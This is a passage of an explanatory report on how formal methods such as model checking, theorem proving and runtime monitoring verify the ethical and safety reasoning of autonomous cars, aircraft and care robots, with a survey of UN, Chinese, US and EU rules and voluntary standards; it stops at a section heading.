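# Ethical Requirements on the Reasoning of Safety-Critical Autonomous Machines, and How Formal Methods Check Them

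## What is a safety-critical intelligent machine, and what is formal verification?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or grave damage, such as a train's brakes or an airliner's autopilot. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Some machines are both, and their designers have to make sure that the machine's choices, as well as its parts, are safe and acceptable. Formal verification is one way to do this. It uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property.

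The standard example on the road is the self-driving car, which has to obey traffic law. But Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, acknowledges that people would expect a human driver to break some rules in particular situations. In the air, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its options are a field with power lines over it, a field with people in it, an empty public road and perhaps an empty field. In care, a robot may remind an older person to take medicine. If the person refuses, the robot has to ask again, let the matter drop or call a nurse, and each choice compromises the person's health, privacy or independence to some degree.

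Autonomy comes in degrees. A semi-autonomous robot shares the planning with a human operator, while a fully autonomous one does its task without human intervention. Engineers have made scales of autonomy for undersea vehicles, spacecraft and cars, but Luckcuck notes that none has been generally adopted. A buyer or regulator therefore learns little from the word "autonomous" without a list of the decisions the machine makes alone.

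Above all, people want the reasoning behind those decisions to be predictable, contestable and compliant with norms. It is predictable if people can know in advance how the machine will behave in stated conditions, or at least set bounds on that behaviour. It is contestable if people can challenge a decision, or the reasoning behind it, and have errors corrected. It complies with norms if the machine keeps to the social, legal and ethical standards of the place where it works.

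### Why some designers want the machine to consider right and wrong

*Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 research seminar, describes two strategies that long allowed engineers to avoid the problem. Operators kept the machine in a strictly controlled environment, as with factory arms and automated trains, or designers made it too weak to do much harm, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither strategy suits a care robot, which shares rooms with people and must be physically capable of helping them.

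Writing more rules gives a machine what Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, call "bounded morality", meaning that it behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers foresaw. They doubted that designers would foresee enough. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to one machine, so there may be nobody who fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs. Allen and colleagues concluded that the machine itself must be able to assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. Dennis and Fisher similarly argue that the more changeable and uncertain a machine's surroundings are, the harder it is to settle at design time what the right action would be.

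This argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere. Designers no longer have to list every situation, but they still have to choose the right principles or train them into the machine beforehand, and they have to get its grasp of the facts right. The machine could also hand hard cases to a person, and Allen and colleagues themselves recommended more human intervention if the limits of ethical machines became clear. That works for the refused medicine but badly for a car with half a second to act.

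The philosopher James Moor set out four kinds of ethical agent in 2006, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives everyday examples. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is one whose designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. An example is a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground, which its designers built to prevent harm although the alarm itself has no concept of harm. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, even where principles conflict. A full ethical agent also makes such judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

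In the emergency landing example, an aircraft with a fixed instruction never to land where its camera detects people is an implicit ethical agent, while one that ranks harm to people as worse than damage to property and compares landing sites by that ranking is an explicit one. Moor thought research should focus on explicit agents because they are sophisticated enough to matter and do not depend on anyone building a conscious machine. He added that their competence does not settle whether people should use them. For example, a person might reasonably prefer to choose their own next meal even if a robot would choose it well.

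The roboticist Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, judges the step from impact to implicit agents small, the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger, and the step from explicit to full agents enormous. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Whether these systems are called agents makes little difference to verification. Dennis and Fisher keep the term "agent" but deny that explicit ethical systems are full moral agents, and for that reason they place the duty to ensure ethical reasoning on whoever develops or deploys the system.

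*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) gave an early account of the three strategies that researchers still distinguish for building an explicit ethical agent. Top-down designers start from an ethical theory or a set of rules and program the machine to apply it. Bottom-up designers train the machine on examples so that it learns to behave ethically. Hybrid designs combine the two. For example, a machine might learn from data how bad various outcomes are, then apply a fixed ethical rule to those values.

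Each strategy has problems. Moral rules conflict and are often vague, and Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. Training avoids the need for one, but it requires many examples labelled with the right answers, and moral philosophers disagree about the answers. A trained machine may also be unable to explain why its action was the moral one. The strategies also differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Written rules are symbols that a mathematical tool can examine, and so are the beliefs, goals and plans of a rational agent, a type of decision-making program that people can inspect. Dennis and Fisher therefore find top-down systems generally easier to verify than bottom-up ones, and they add that a hybrid is also easier to verify if what it learns is expressed as explicit rules.

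### A model, a property and every run

The aim of formal verification is to establish that a model of the system, M, satisfies a property, φ (phi). This is written M ⊨ φ.

In the simplest case, M consists of a finite set of states, a list of which states can follow which, a start state, and labels recording the basic facts that hold in each state. A run is an infinite path through the states that begins at the start state. The property φ is a statement in temporal logic, a notation for describing change over time, with operators G for "always" and F for "eventually". For a property of this sort, M ⊨ φ means that φ is true of every run.

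Suppose a robot carries medicine along a corridor in a care home, and its programmers made it look at the corridor before it sets off, but not afterwards. Four states are enough to describe this robot.

| State | Robot | Corridor ahead | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | waiting | clear | s1, s2 |
| s1 | moving | clear | s0, s3 |
| s2 | waiting | person in the way | s0 |
| s3 | moving | person in the way | s2 |

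The property is that the robot never moves while a person is in its way. In symbols, this is G ¬(moving ∧ person), where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks the property. For a property like this one, the search algorithm fits on a lecture slide in TU Wien's course on program verification (TU Wien, 2024). The checker keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of the states it has already found. It removes the state at the front of the queue and tests it. If the state passes, the checker adds any new successors to the back and continues until the queue is empty.

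Here the checker starts with s0, which passes, and adds s1 and s2 to the queue. State s1 also passes. One of its successors is s0, which has already been checked, and the other is s3, which joins the queue. State s2 passes and adds nothing new. In s3 the robot is moving and a person is in the way, so the property fails. The checker traces its path back and reports the run s0, s1, s3 as a counterexample. In this run, the corridor is clear, the robot sets off, someone steps out of a room, and the robot keeps going. Because the checker goes through the queue in order, we know that no shorter counterexample exists.

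The programmers now make the robot watch the corridor all the time and stop when anyone appears. In the model, s1 now leads to s2 instead of s3. The checker runs again, visits s0, s1 and s2, and empties its queue without reaching s3. The robot can wait and move in infinitely many different orders, but all of these runs stay within the same three states, and none of those states violates the property. Every run therefore satisfies φ, so M ⊨ φ now holds.

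Safety properties mean that nothing bad happens, and liveness properties mean that something good happens. The repaired robot fails the simple liveness property F moving, which means that the robot eventually moves. The counterexample is the run s0, s2, s0, s2, repeated forever, in which someone steps into the corridor each time the robot is about to leave. An engineer has to judge whether this is a fault or an oddity of the model. If people would never behave this way, the engineer can add an assumption that excludes such runs.

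Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded model checking in 1981. In *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, Clarke says that some people use the method only for its counterexamples. The main obstacle is size, because a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states. Ten copies of the corridor robot would give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, states, about as many as Emerson thought a checker that stores states one by one could manage. Researchers have since handled far more by representing large sets of states compactly and by using abstraction, which leaves inessential detail out of the model. The risk is that abstraction also leaves out something that matters. The repaired robot in the model stops the instant a person appears, but a real one needs some distance to brake, and searching the model's four states could not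 reveal the difference.

### Theorem proving, testing and monitoring

Theorem proving also gives a mathematical guarantee, but it uses deduction instead of search. People use software to help them derive the property step by step from a logical description of the system. The method can handle infinitely many states, which arise when speed and distance can take any value. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles. Their software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. However, theorem proving takes more skill to learn than model checking, and its results are harder to explain to outsiders.

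Testing means running the machine, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. It can expose faults in parts that a model omits, such as worn brakes, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. For example, testers would have passed the faulty corridor robot if they never had anyone step out after it set off. Physical tests can also be slow, and dangerous to the testers. Simulation is surprisingly helpful. In a study that Luckcuck cites, Sotiropoulos and colleagues used a crude simulation to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. However, the study covered only one robot, and the comparison leaves out any bugs that the field test missed.

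A monitor is a separate program that compares the machine's behaviour with a formal specification while the machine operates, and raises an alarm or logs the failure when the two differ. If it can also block or change the machine's actions, engineers call this runtime enforcement. A monitor checks only the run in progress, but it can catch a mismatch between the design-time model and the world, which Luckcuck calls the reality gap. He describes a vehicle whose designers used both model checking and monitoring. Model checking showed in advance that the vehicle keeps a safe distance in a modelled environment. On the road, a monitor checks that the surroundings still fit the model, and the vehicle makes a safe stop when they do not.

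### Verification and validation

All these methods take the property as given. Verification checks whether the system satisfies it, and validation checks whether it is the property people wanted. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

If the corridor robot never leaves its starting place, it satisfies the requirement "never move while a person is in the way" but delivers no medicine. A proof that it meets this requirement would be correct, even though the requirement is incomplete. A checker will detect the failure only if someone also writes a requirement that the medicine should arrive.

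Dennis and Fisher acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They and their colleagues once used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a trial code of ethics. These laws put preventing harm to humans first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. Model checking showed that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or the second. This verified the program against Asimov's ranking but did not validate the ranking itself. Formal tools can still help with validation, but people must first agree on what should happen in a particular scenario. For the emergency landing, the researchers checked that the aircraft would choose the public road only if no empty field was available.

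### Who works on the subject

The researchers come from philosophy, robotics and computer science, and they meet at small specialist workshops. FMAS's *Eighth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists verifying a system's planning, ethical and reconfiguration choices among the key challenges of its field. A newer series, Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR), has run from 2024 to 2026 and deals with ethics directly. Its third meeting took place at the University of Manchester on 3 November 2026. Topics in the call for papers include logics for morality, the verification of ethical reasoning and formal models of accountability (FEAR, 2026). In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reports that Louise Dennis, the programme chair, recalled only about five people at the first workshop. Speakers at the tutorial the day before the 2026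 workshop included a theologian, an economist and an engineer.

Dennis, Fisher and Luckcuck wrote the works cited above while in the same department in Manchester, and Fisher also co-wrote the 2016 seminar report. Their agreement that these machines should use symbolic, inspectable reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from unconnected groups would be.

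## What do laws and standards already require?

Makers of self-driving cars must produce extensive evidence that their cars are safe, and new rules will soon require more. None of the main laws requires formal verification. The most important new rules are two United Nations texts that governments approved on 24 June 2026. Both strongly require compliance with norms, especially traffic law. They require predictability only indirectly, and they give injured people no way to challenge a machine's decision.

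### The UN driving rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, produced both texts. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in stated conditions. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the rules apply from Level 3 of the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3, a person may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals. Simpler aids such as adaptive cruise control are not covered.

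The system's central duty is to be free of unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes requirements that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and, if it cannot avoid one, "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft set no numerical limits. To check the collision requirement with a model checker, an engineer would have to define "cause". If a car runs into the back of a robotaxi stopped at a red light, the robotaxi clearly did not cause the collision. The cause is less clear if the robotaxi was hit after braking sharply for a plastic bag.

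The system must also obey traffic law and must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. Programmers who took the disruption rule too literally could build a car that never joins a main road from a slip road. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed new wording for the guidance on this rule, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a website that indexes UN drafting papers. The new wording would make clear that a car may join from a slip road or wait at an unprotected turn, even if other drivers then have to adjust their speed.

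The vehicle's maker must run a safety management system, a set of internal procedures that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its service. Auditors from inside and outside the company must examine this system periodically. Under the draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks for a safety policy, a clear organisational structure and evidence of commitment to safety.

The maker must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case describes the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Sidley notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests, and that the maker must show its simulations are credible.

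Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). This approach suits a technology that varies a lot between makers, and a fixed list of tests would tempt makers to tune their cars to the list. However, two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom also listed requirements in the draft text that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.

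Every vehicle needs a data recorder for automated driving. Sidley reports that the maker must supply the data in a standard format, with information that helps others interpret it. This will help investigators establish what the car did, but it may be much less helpful in explaining why, because the duty covers data on safety-related performance, not a readable account of the system's reasoning.

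After the car goes on sale, the maker must monitor how it drives, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Crashes are rare, so regulators would also like early warnings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested some possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. However, the data came from human drivers, and automated cars may crash in different ways.

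### The competent and careful driver

The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the phrase "competent and careful" does not specify how quickly such a driver reacts or how much room they leave.

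The draft guidance largely leaves makers to decide how to define a careful driver. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the careful driver a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Makers should explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for national differences. They may combine several approaches, and the guidance favours none of them. It gives examples of two types. In a reference-driver approach, the maker compares the system with a model of a driver or with data on real ones. In a behaviour-based approach, the maker sets out what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a parked bus, and shows that the system does the same.

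The result can depend on which human driver an automated car is compared with. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person steps into the road 30 metres ahead, and full braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 24 metres and misses the person. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres to stop, and hits the person at about 29 km/h. Both reaction times are within the ordinary human range. An automated car that hit the person at 15 km/h would do worse than the first driver and better than the second.

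Both of these imaginary drivers do nothing until the danger appears, then brake fully. Many careful people would have slowed down earlier because they saw children on the pavement. A maker that models only emergency reactions could therefore set the standard too low, even if it assumes a quick reaction time.

Makers also have to decide whether to compare the system with the driver case by case or over millions of kilometres. An automated car could have far fewer crashes overall than people and still hit someone a careful driver would have avoided. The overall crash rate matters more for the number of deaths, but a court or a bereaved family will ask about the single case.

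Leaving makers this freedom seems reasonable in a first set of rules, because nobody has yet shown that one comparator suits buses, taxis and delivery vehicles in every country. But it means that the maker has to turn "competent and careful" into a property that can be verified, and the authority that reviews the safety case has to validate the maker's version.

That authority may have to start without finished guidance. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum is not due to consider adopting the guidance until March 2027. If adopted, the guidance will explain the rules without adding obligations.

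### Two instruments and their dates

The two UN texts share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Inside Global Tech explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law.

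The UN Regulation is not yet in force, although the treaty's committee voted for it in June. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or that give notice that they will not apply it from that date. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the correct month for the Regulation, January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly one month.

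The Global Technical Regulation has no equivalent date. The 1998 treaty's committee established it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says each member is expected to begin its own process for incorporating some or all of the text. A country that finds it cannot do so tells the World Forum why in writing.

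If the first authority to examine a car compares it with an undemanding model of a careful driver, mutual recognition still lets the car enter other countries on that approval. This gives makers a reason to apply wherever they expect the easiest examination. Shared guidance should reduce the problem, but it has been delayed.

Governments have begun planning a second phase of work. In October 2026, Japan proposed that it cover end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan worries that people can see little of how these systems decide, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands proposed that makers run a management system for AI, with controls on data, model development and changes. This would regulate makers' procedures and avoid product-specific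 AI tests.

### China and the United States

China has moved faster than the other members of the 1998 treaty. Its mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Within their stated conditions, Level 4 systems can drive without a person ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the government published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

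China's industry ministry says the standard covers all the core technical content of the Global Technical Regulation and adds detail. In a statement carried by TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*, the ministry lists separate requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, more detail on training and informing users, and a common set of standard test scenarios. The scenarios are the biggest departure from the UN approach. They make results easier to compare between manufacturers and give formal modellers specific situations to model, but they have the usual limits of testing.

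The Chinese standard and the UN text both address the transfer of control between the machine and a person. Under the Chinese standard, if the person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the car must perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimum-risk condition, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. The UN text raises the opposite problem of a person who wants control back. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned in September 2026 that people could misread the text as requiring the system to start a handover whenever the user asks. For systems that rely on a fallback user, they want the system to start a handover only if it can establish that the person is available to drive. An unconditional override would be simpler and more predictable, but it would let someone who has just woken up take control at motorway speed.

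As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. US companies must still report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Under US law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles (self-certification), whereas in the EU and Japan an authority approves each vehicle type before sale (type approval). *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) compares the two systems and concludes that the risk of bad evidence lies mainly in the paperwork before sale under type approval, and in the reports that reach the regulator after sale under self-certification.

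US rulemaking in 2026 mostly removes obstacles to automated vehicles. For example, NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop the requirement for a gear-position display in automated vehicles that have no manual controls, reasoning that the display exists to help a human driver. A similar notice covers the braking standard. Both were still proposals in July, and neither would regulate how an automated car chooses its actions.

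On 31 July the regulator also opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, verification and obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. The consultation accepts comments until 31 July 2027, so the final guidance is unlikely to appear soon.

The United States may find it difficult to copy the UN approach. Sidley points out that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and "as safe as a competent and careful driver" is neither. The firm thinks the country almost certainly will not write the UN text into its regulations. The American requirement in principle suits formal methods better, since a specific and objective rule is much closer to a property that a checker can test, but no such rule exists yet for the driving decisions of an automated car.

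### The European Union

The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to vehicle occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to this framework.

The European Commission's guidelines on exempting automated vehicles from the ordinary approval rules require a vehicle in automated mode to show "predictable and careful behaviour" and interact appropriately with other road users. Here "predictable" seems to mean that a cyclist or another driver can tell roughly what the car is about to do. This is narrower than requiring predictability in all stated conditions, and the guidelines include no measure of it.

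The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, does not yet bind carmakers directly to its requirements for high-risk systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) says that the Act treats many automated-driving components as high-risk and emphasises risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. But Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval and civil aviation, from most of the Act. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws.

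A care robot that counts as a medical device is more likely to face all the high-risk duties. These include human oversight, so a person must be able to disregard or override the system's output and stop the system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only in listed uses such as credit scoring, which do not include driving.

As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many guides still repeat the original dates, so makers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text.

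### Voluntary standards

ISO 26262, an industry standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has makers analyse hazards and assign each an integrity level from A to D. For software at the two most demanding levels, C and D, it recommends formal verification but does not require it. The recommendation covers whether the software meets its specification, but not whether a driving decision was ethically acceptable.

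Four other voluntary standards address ethics and autonomy more directly. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineering body IEEE, sets out a process for handling values during design. The team identifies the people the system will affect, finds out which of their values are at stake, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. For a care robot, respect for independence might become a requirement that the robot remind a person to take medicine no more than twice. The standard does not set the ranking, so a team could follow every step and still rank the values badly.

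IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask the machine why it just did something, which helps people challenge its decisions. At the next, the user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation, which helps people predict them. Of the standards discussed here, IEEE 7001 comes closest to making either ability testable, but whoever specifies the machine largely decides which level it has to reach.

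IEEE 7009 (2024) covers fail-safe design, which is how an autonomous system should behave when part of it fails. BS 8611, published by the British standards body BSI in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to ethical hazards in robots. It recommends that designers assess risks such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance alongside physical injury, and that people be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. Conforming to them shows that a maker followed good practice, but it doesn't show that the maker's system behaves correctly.

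### Where each demand appears

In this table, "partly" means that a duty helps with the demand without stating it as a requirement on the machine's reasoning.

| Instrument | Status | Predictability | Contestability | Compliance with norms | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding where applied, from about 30 January 2027 | Partly: stated operating conditions | Absent; recorded data may help | Required: traffic law, careful driving | Not required |
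| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Template for national law | Partly: stated operating conditions | Absent; recorded data may help | Included: traffic law, careful driving | Not required |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 for new types | Partly: standard test scenarios | Absent | Required, following the UN content | Not required |
| US federal vehicle rules | No rule on automated driving behaviour | Absent | Absent | Absent; state traffic laws apply | Not required |
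| EU exemption guidelines | Guidance for approval authorities | Required by name, without a measure | Absent | Required: careful driving, obeying officials | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but mostly not for type-approved cars | Partly: accuracy and robustness | Partly: logs, oversight, some explanations | Partly: risks to fundamental rights | Not required |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Partly: behaviour under faults | Absent | Absent | Recommended at levels C and D |
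| IEEE 7000 | Voluntary | Absent | Partly: traceable design choices | Process for choosing values | Not required |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Partly: answers to "what if" questions | Partly: explanations of actions | Absent | Not required |
| IEEE 7009 | Voluntary | Partly: behaviour on failure | Absent | Absent | Not required |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary guide | Absent | Partly: a responsible person | Assessment of ethical hazards | Not required |

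## When is a machine's reasoning predictable?

The European guidelines that ask automated vehicles for predictable behaviour include no measure of it. A single measure would not be enough, because "predictable" can mean at least four things:

- The machine is repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output.
- It is bounded, so every possible run stays within a stated limit.
- It is low-risk, so the chance of a stated bad outcome is below a stated number.
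- It is easy to anticipate, so people nearby can tell what it is about to do.

A machine can be repeatable, bounded or easy to anticipate without having the other two properties. If a delivery robot in a care home chooses its route by the exact millisecond at which it sets off, it is repeatable, but nobody in the corridor could guess which way it will turn. If it chose its route at random but never went faster than 3 km/h, it would be bounded but not repeatable. A robot that always drives straight on, even when someone is in the way, is easy to anticipate but dangerous.

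If every run of a model stays within a limit, the chance of exceeding that limit is zero, but only in that model. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) models an uncrewed aircraft that has to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. With a perfect sensor, it does so in every run. The paper then assumes that the sensor misses 5% of approaching aircraft. Using PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, it finds a 0.867 chance that the aircraft responds every time it should. This is lower than 0.95, presumably because one run can contain several encounters and a single miss makes the whole run a failure. With three independent encounters, for example, the chance of detecting all of them is 0.95³, or about 0.857.

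Webster and colleagues cite a requirement from aviation regulators that a single failure with potentially catastrophic effects occur no more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. Their own figure is per run, not per hour, so the two are not directly comparable, but a sensor that misses one aircraft in 20 is clearly far too unreliable.

Predictability matters a great deal in the air. The head-on rule works because each pilot expects the other to turn right too. The same researchers also built a version of the aircraft that considers the other pilot's apparent intention. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would take both aircraft to the same side, so the uncrewed aircraft turns left as well. This breaks the written rule, so the researchers replaced the original property with three, covering intentions to turn right, to turn left and unknown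 intentions, and all three held. The new aircraft is as bounded as the old one, but someone who knows only the rulebook would sometimes expect the wrong turn. The researchers reply that a competent human pilot would do the same. That seems right for the pilot who has just dropped a wing, but perhaps not for a third pilot watching from further away.

### Separating the decisions from the flying

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes a way to prove bounds on a machine's decisions even though nobody can fully model its surroundings. Designers put the high-level choices in a rational agent, separate from the low-level control software. They then verify what the agent decides given its beliefs, not what happens in the world afterwards.

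The resulting machine has three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as sensors and engines. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot that holds a course. The top layer is the agent, which chooses the destination, changes the route and responds to emergencies. In the talk *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) described the agent as making the decisions that the pilot used to make. Engineers test the hardware in real conditions, analyse the control layer with mathematics and simulation, and formally verify the agent. The control layer may contain neural networks, which this method does not verify.

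The separation makes an exhaustive search feasible. An aircraft's speed and position can take infinitely many values, but the agent rarely uses exact values. The control layer sends it signals, usually yes or no, that indicate whether the aircraft has crossed some threshold. With ten yes-or-no signals, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations at any moment.

A belief in this kind of program is an entry in its store of information, such as "the aircraft is in normal flight", and it may be false. A goal is something the program is meant to bring about, and an intention is a goal it is currently pursuing, together with the remaining steps. A plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of deeds, which the program carries out when the trigger occurs and the guard is true. These terms are metaphors, and the researchers do not suggest that the program has beliefs in the way a person does.

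The Liverpool group writes its agents in Gwendolen, a programming language designed for verification. A Gwendolen agent repeats a reasoning cycle in which it adds beliefs from its sensors, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out deeds. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), wrote an aircraft agent with 44 plans. In a head-on encounter near an aerodrome, it works as follows:

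1. The sensor unit reports an approaching object, and the agent adds the report to its beliefs.
2. The agent asks the navigation manager for its report, which is that the aircraft needs to change heading.
3. The agent adopts the goal of deciding between the two reports.
4. This goal triggers a plan whose guard is the belief that the aircraft is in normal flight. The plan gives the agent a new goal, which is to deal with the object first.
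5. The new goal triggers another plan. The agent changes its recorded direction to "right", then records that it is in an emergency manoeuvre and that an object is approaching.

The order of priority matters because aircraft near an aerodrome must normally make all turns to the left. If the agent dealt with navigation first, it could turn the wrong way.

### How AJPF searches an agent's choices

The group's model checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that runs a Java program inside a modified virtual machine and explores every path the program could take. Most model checkers need someone to write a separate model of the program first. AJPF checks the agent's own code, so nobody has to show that a model matches the program, although the environment still has to be modelled.

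*Model Checking AORTA* (2015), a paper on agents that reason about organisations, describes how AJPF searches a system's possible runs. At each step, AJPF checks whether the system has finished. If it has not, a scheduler chooses which active agent runs next. When several things could happen, AJPF follows one path to its end, backtracks to the branching point and follows another. It compares each state with those already seen to avoid exploring any state twice. A component called a listener checks the property throughout. If the property fails, AJPF reports the run as a counterexample.

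The researchers first work out which messages the agent could receive from outside, and AJPF then tries every combination of them. The search covers both the case where a sensor report arrives and the case where it doesn't, so the result does not depend on anyone's estimate of how often aircraft meet head-on.

### One collision-avoidance rule as a formula

Under the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air, when two aircraft approach head-on and are in danger of colliding, "each shall alter its course to the right". For the 44-plan agent, the researchers wrote this as:

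G (B approaching → B direction-right)

G again means "always", B means "the agent believes" and → means "implies". In every run, whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching, it must also believe that its direction is to the right.

AJPF verified that the agent satisfied the formula. The researchers then introduced a typical programming error by removing the priority between avoiding the object and changing heading. With this error, the agent started to turn right and then turned left to navigate. AJPF detected the error when checking the same formula.

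The proof shows only that, for every combination of messages in the model, the agent has "right" as its direction whenever it believes "an object is approaching". It does not show that the sensor detects the other aircraft, that the control layer carries out the turn, or that the turn comes soon enough.

The formula could also be true of an aircraft that ignored every warning. In the plan that Webster and colleagues print, the agent records the approaching object only after changing direction. If another bug stopped the agent from ever reaching that plan, it might never record an object at all. A second property could exclude this by requiring every sensor warning to lead to the avoidance plan.

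The group's later formula comes closer to that. If the agent believes there is an intruder aircraft, it must eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase:

G (B intruder → F B emergency-avoid)

However, F ("eventually") sets no deadline, so an agent that responded after the collision would still satisfy the formula. Some model checkers can check a deadline, such as five seconds. Fisher's talk gave an example of a requirement with both a deadline and a probability. If a patient is in danger, the controller must believe with 95% probability that a helper robot will have the goal of assisting within two minutes.

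### What the aircraft studies found

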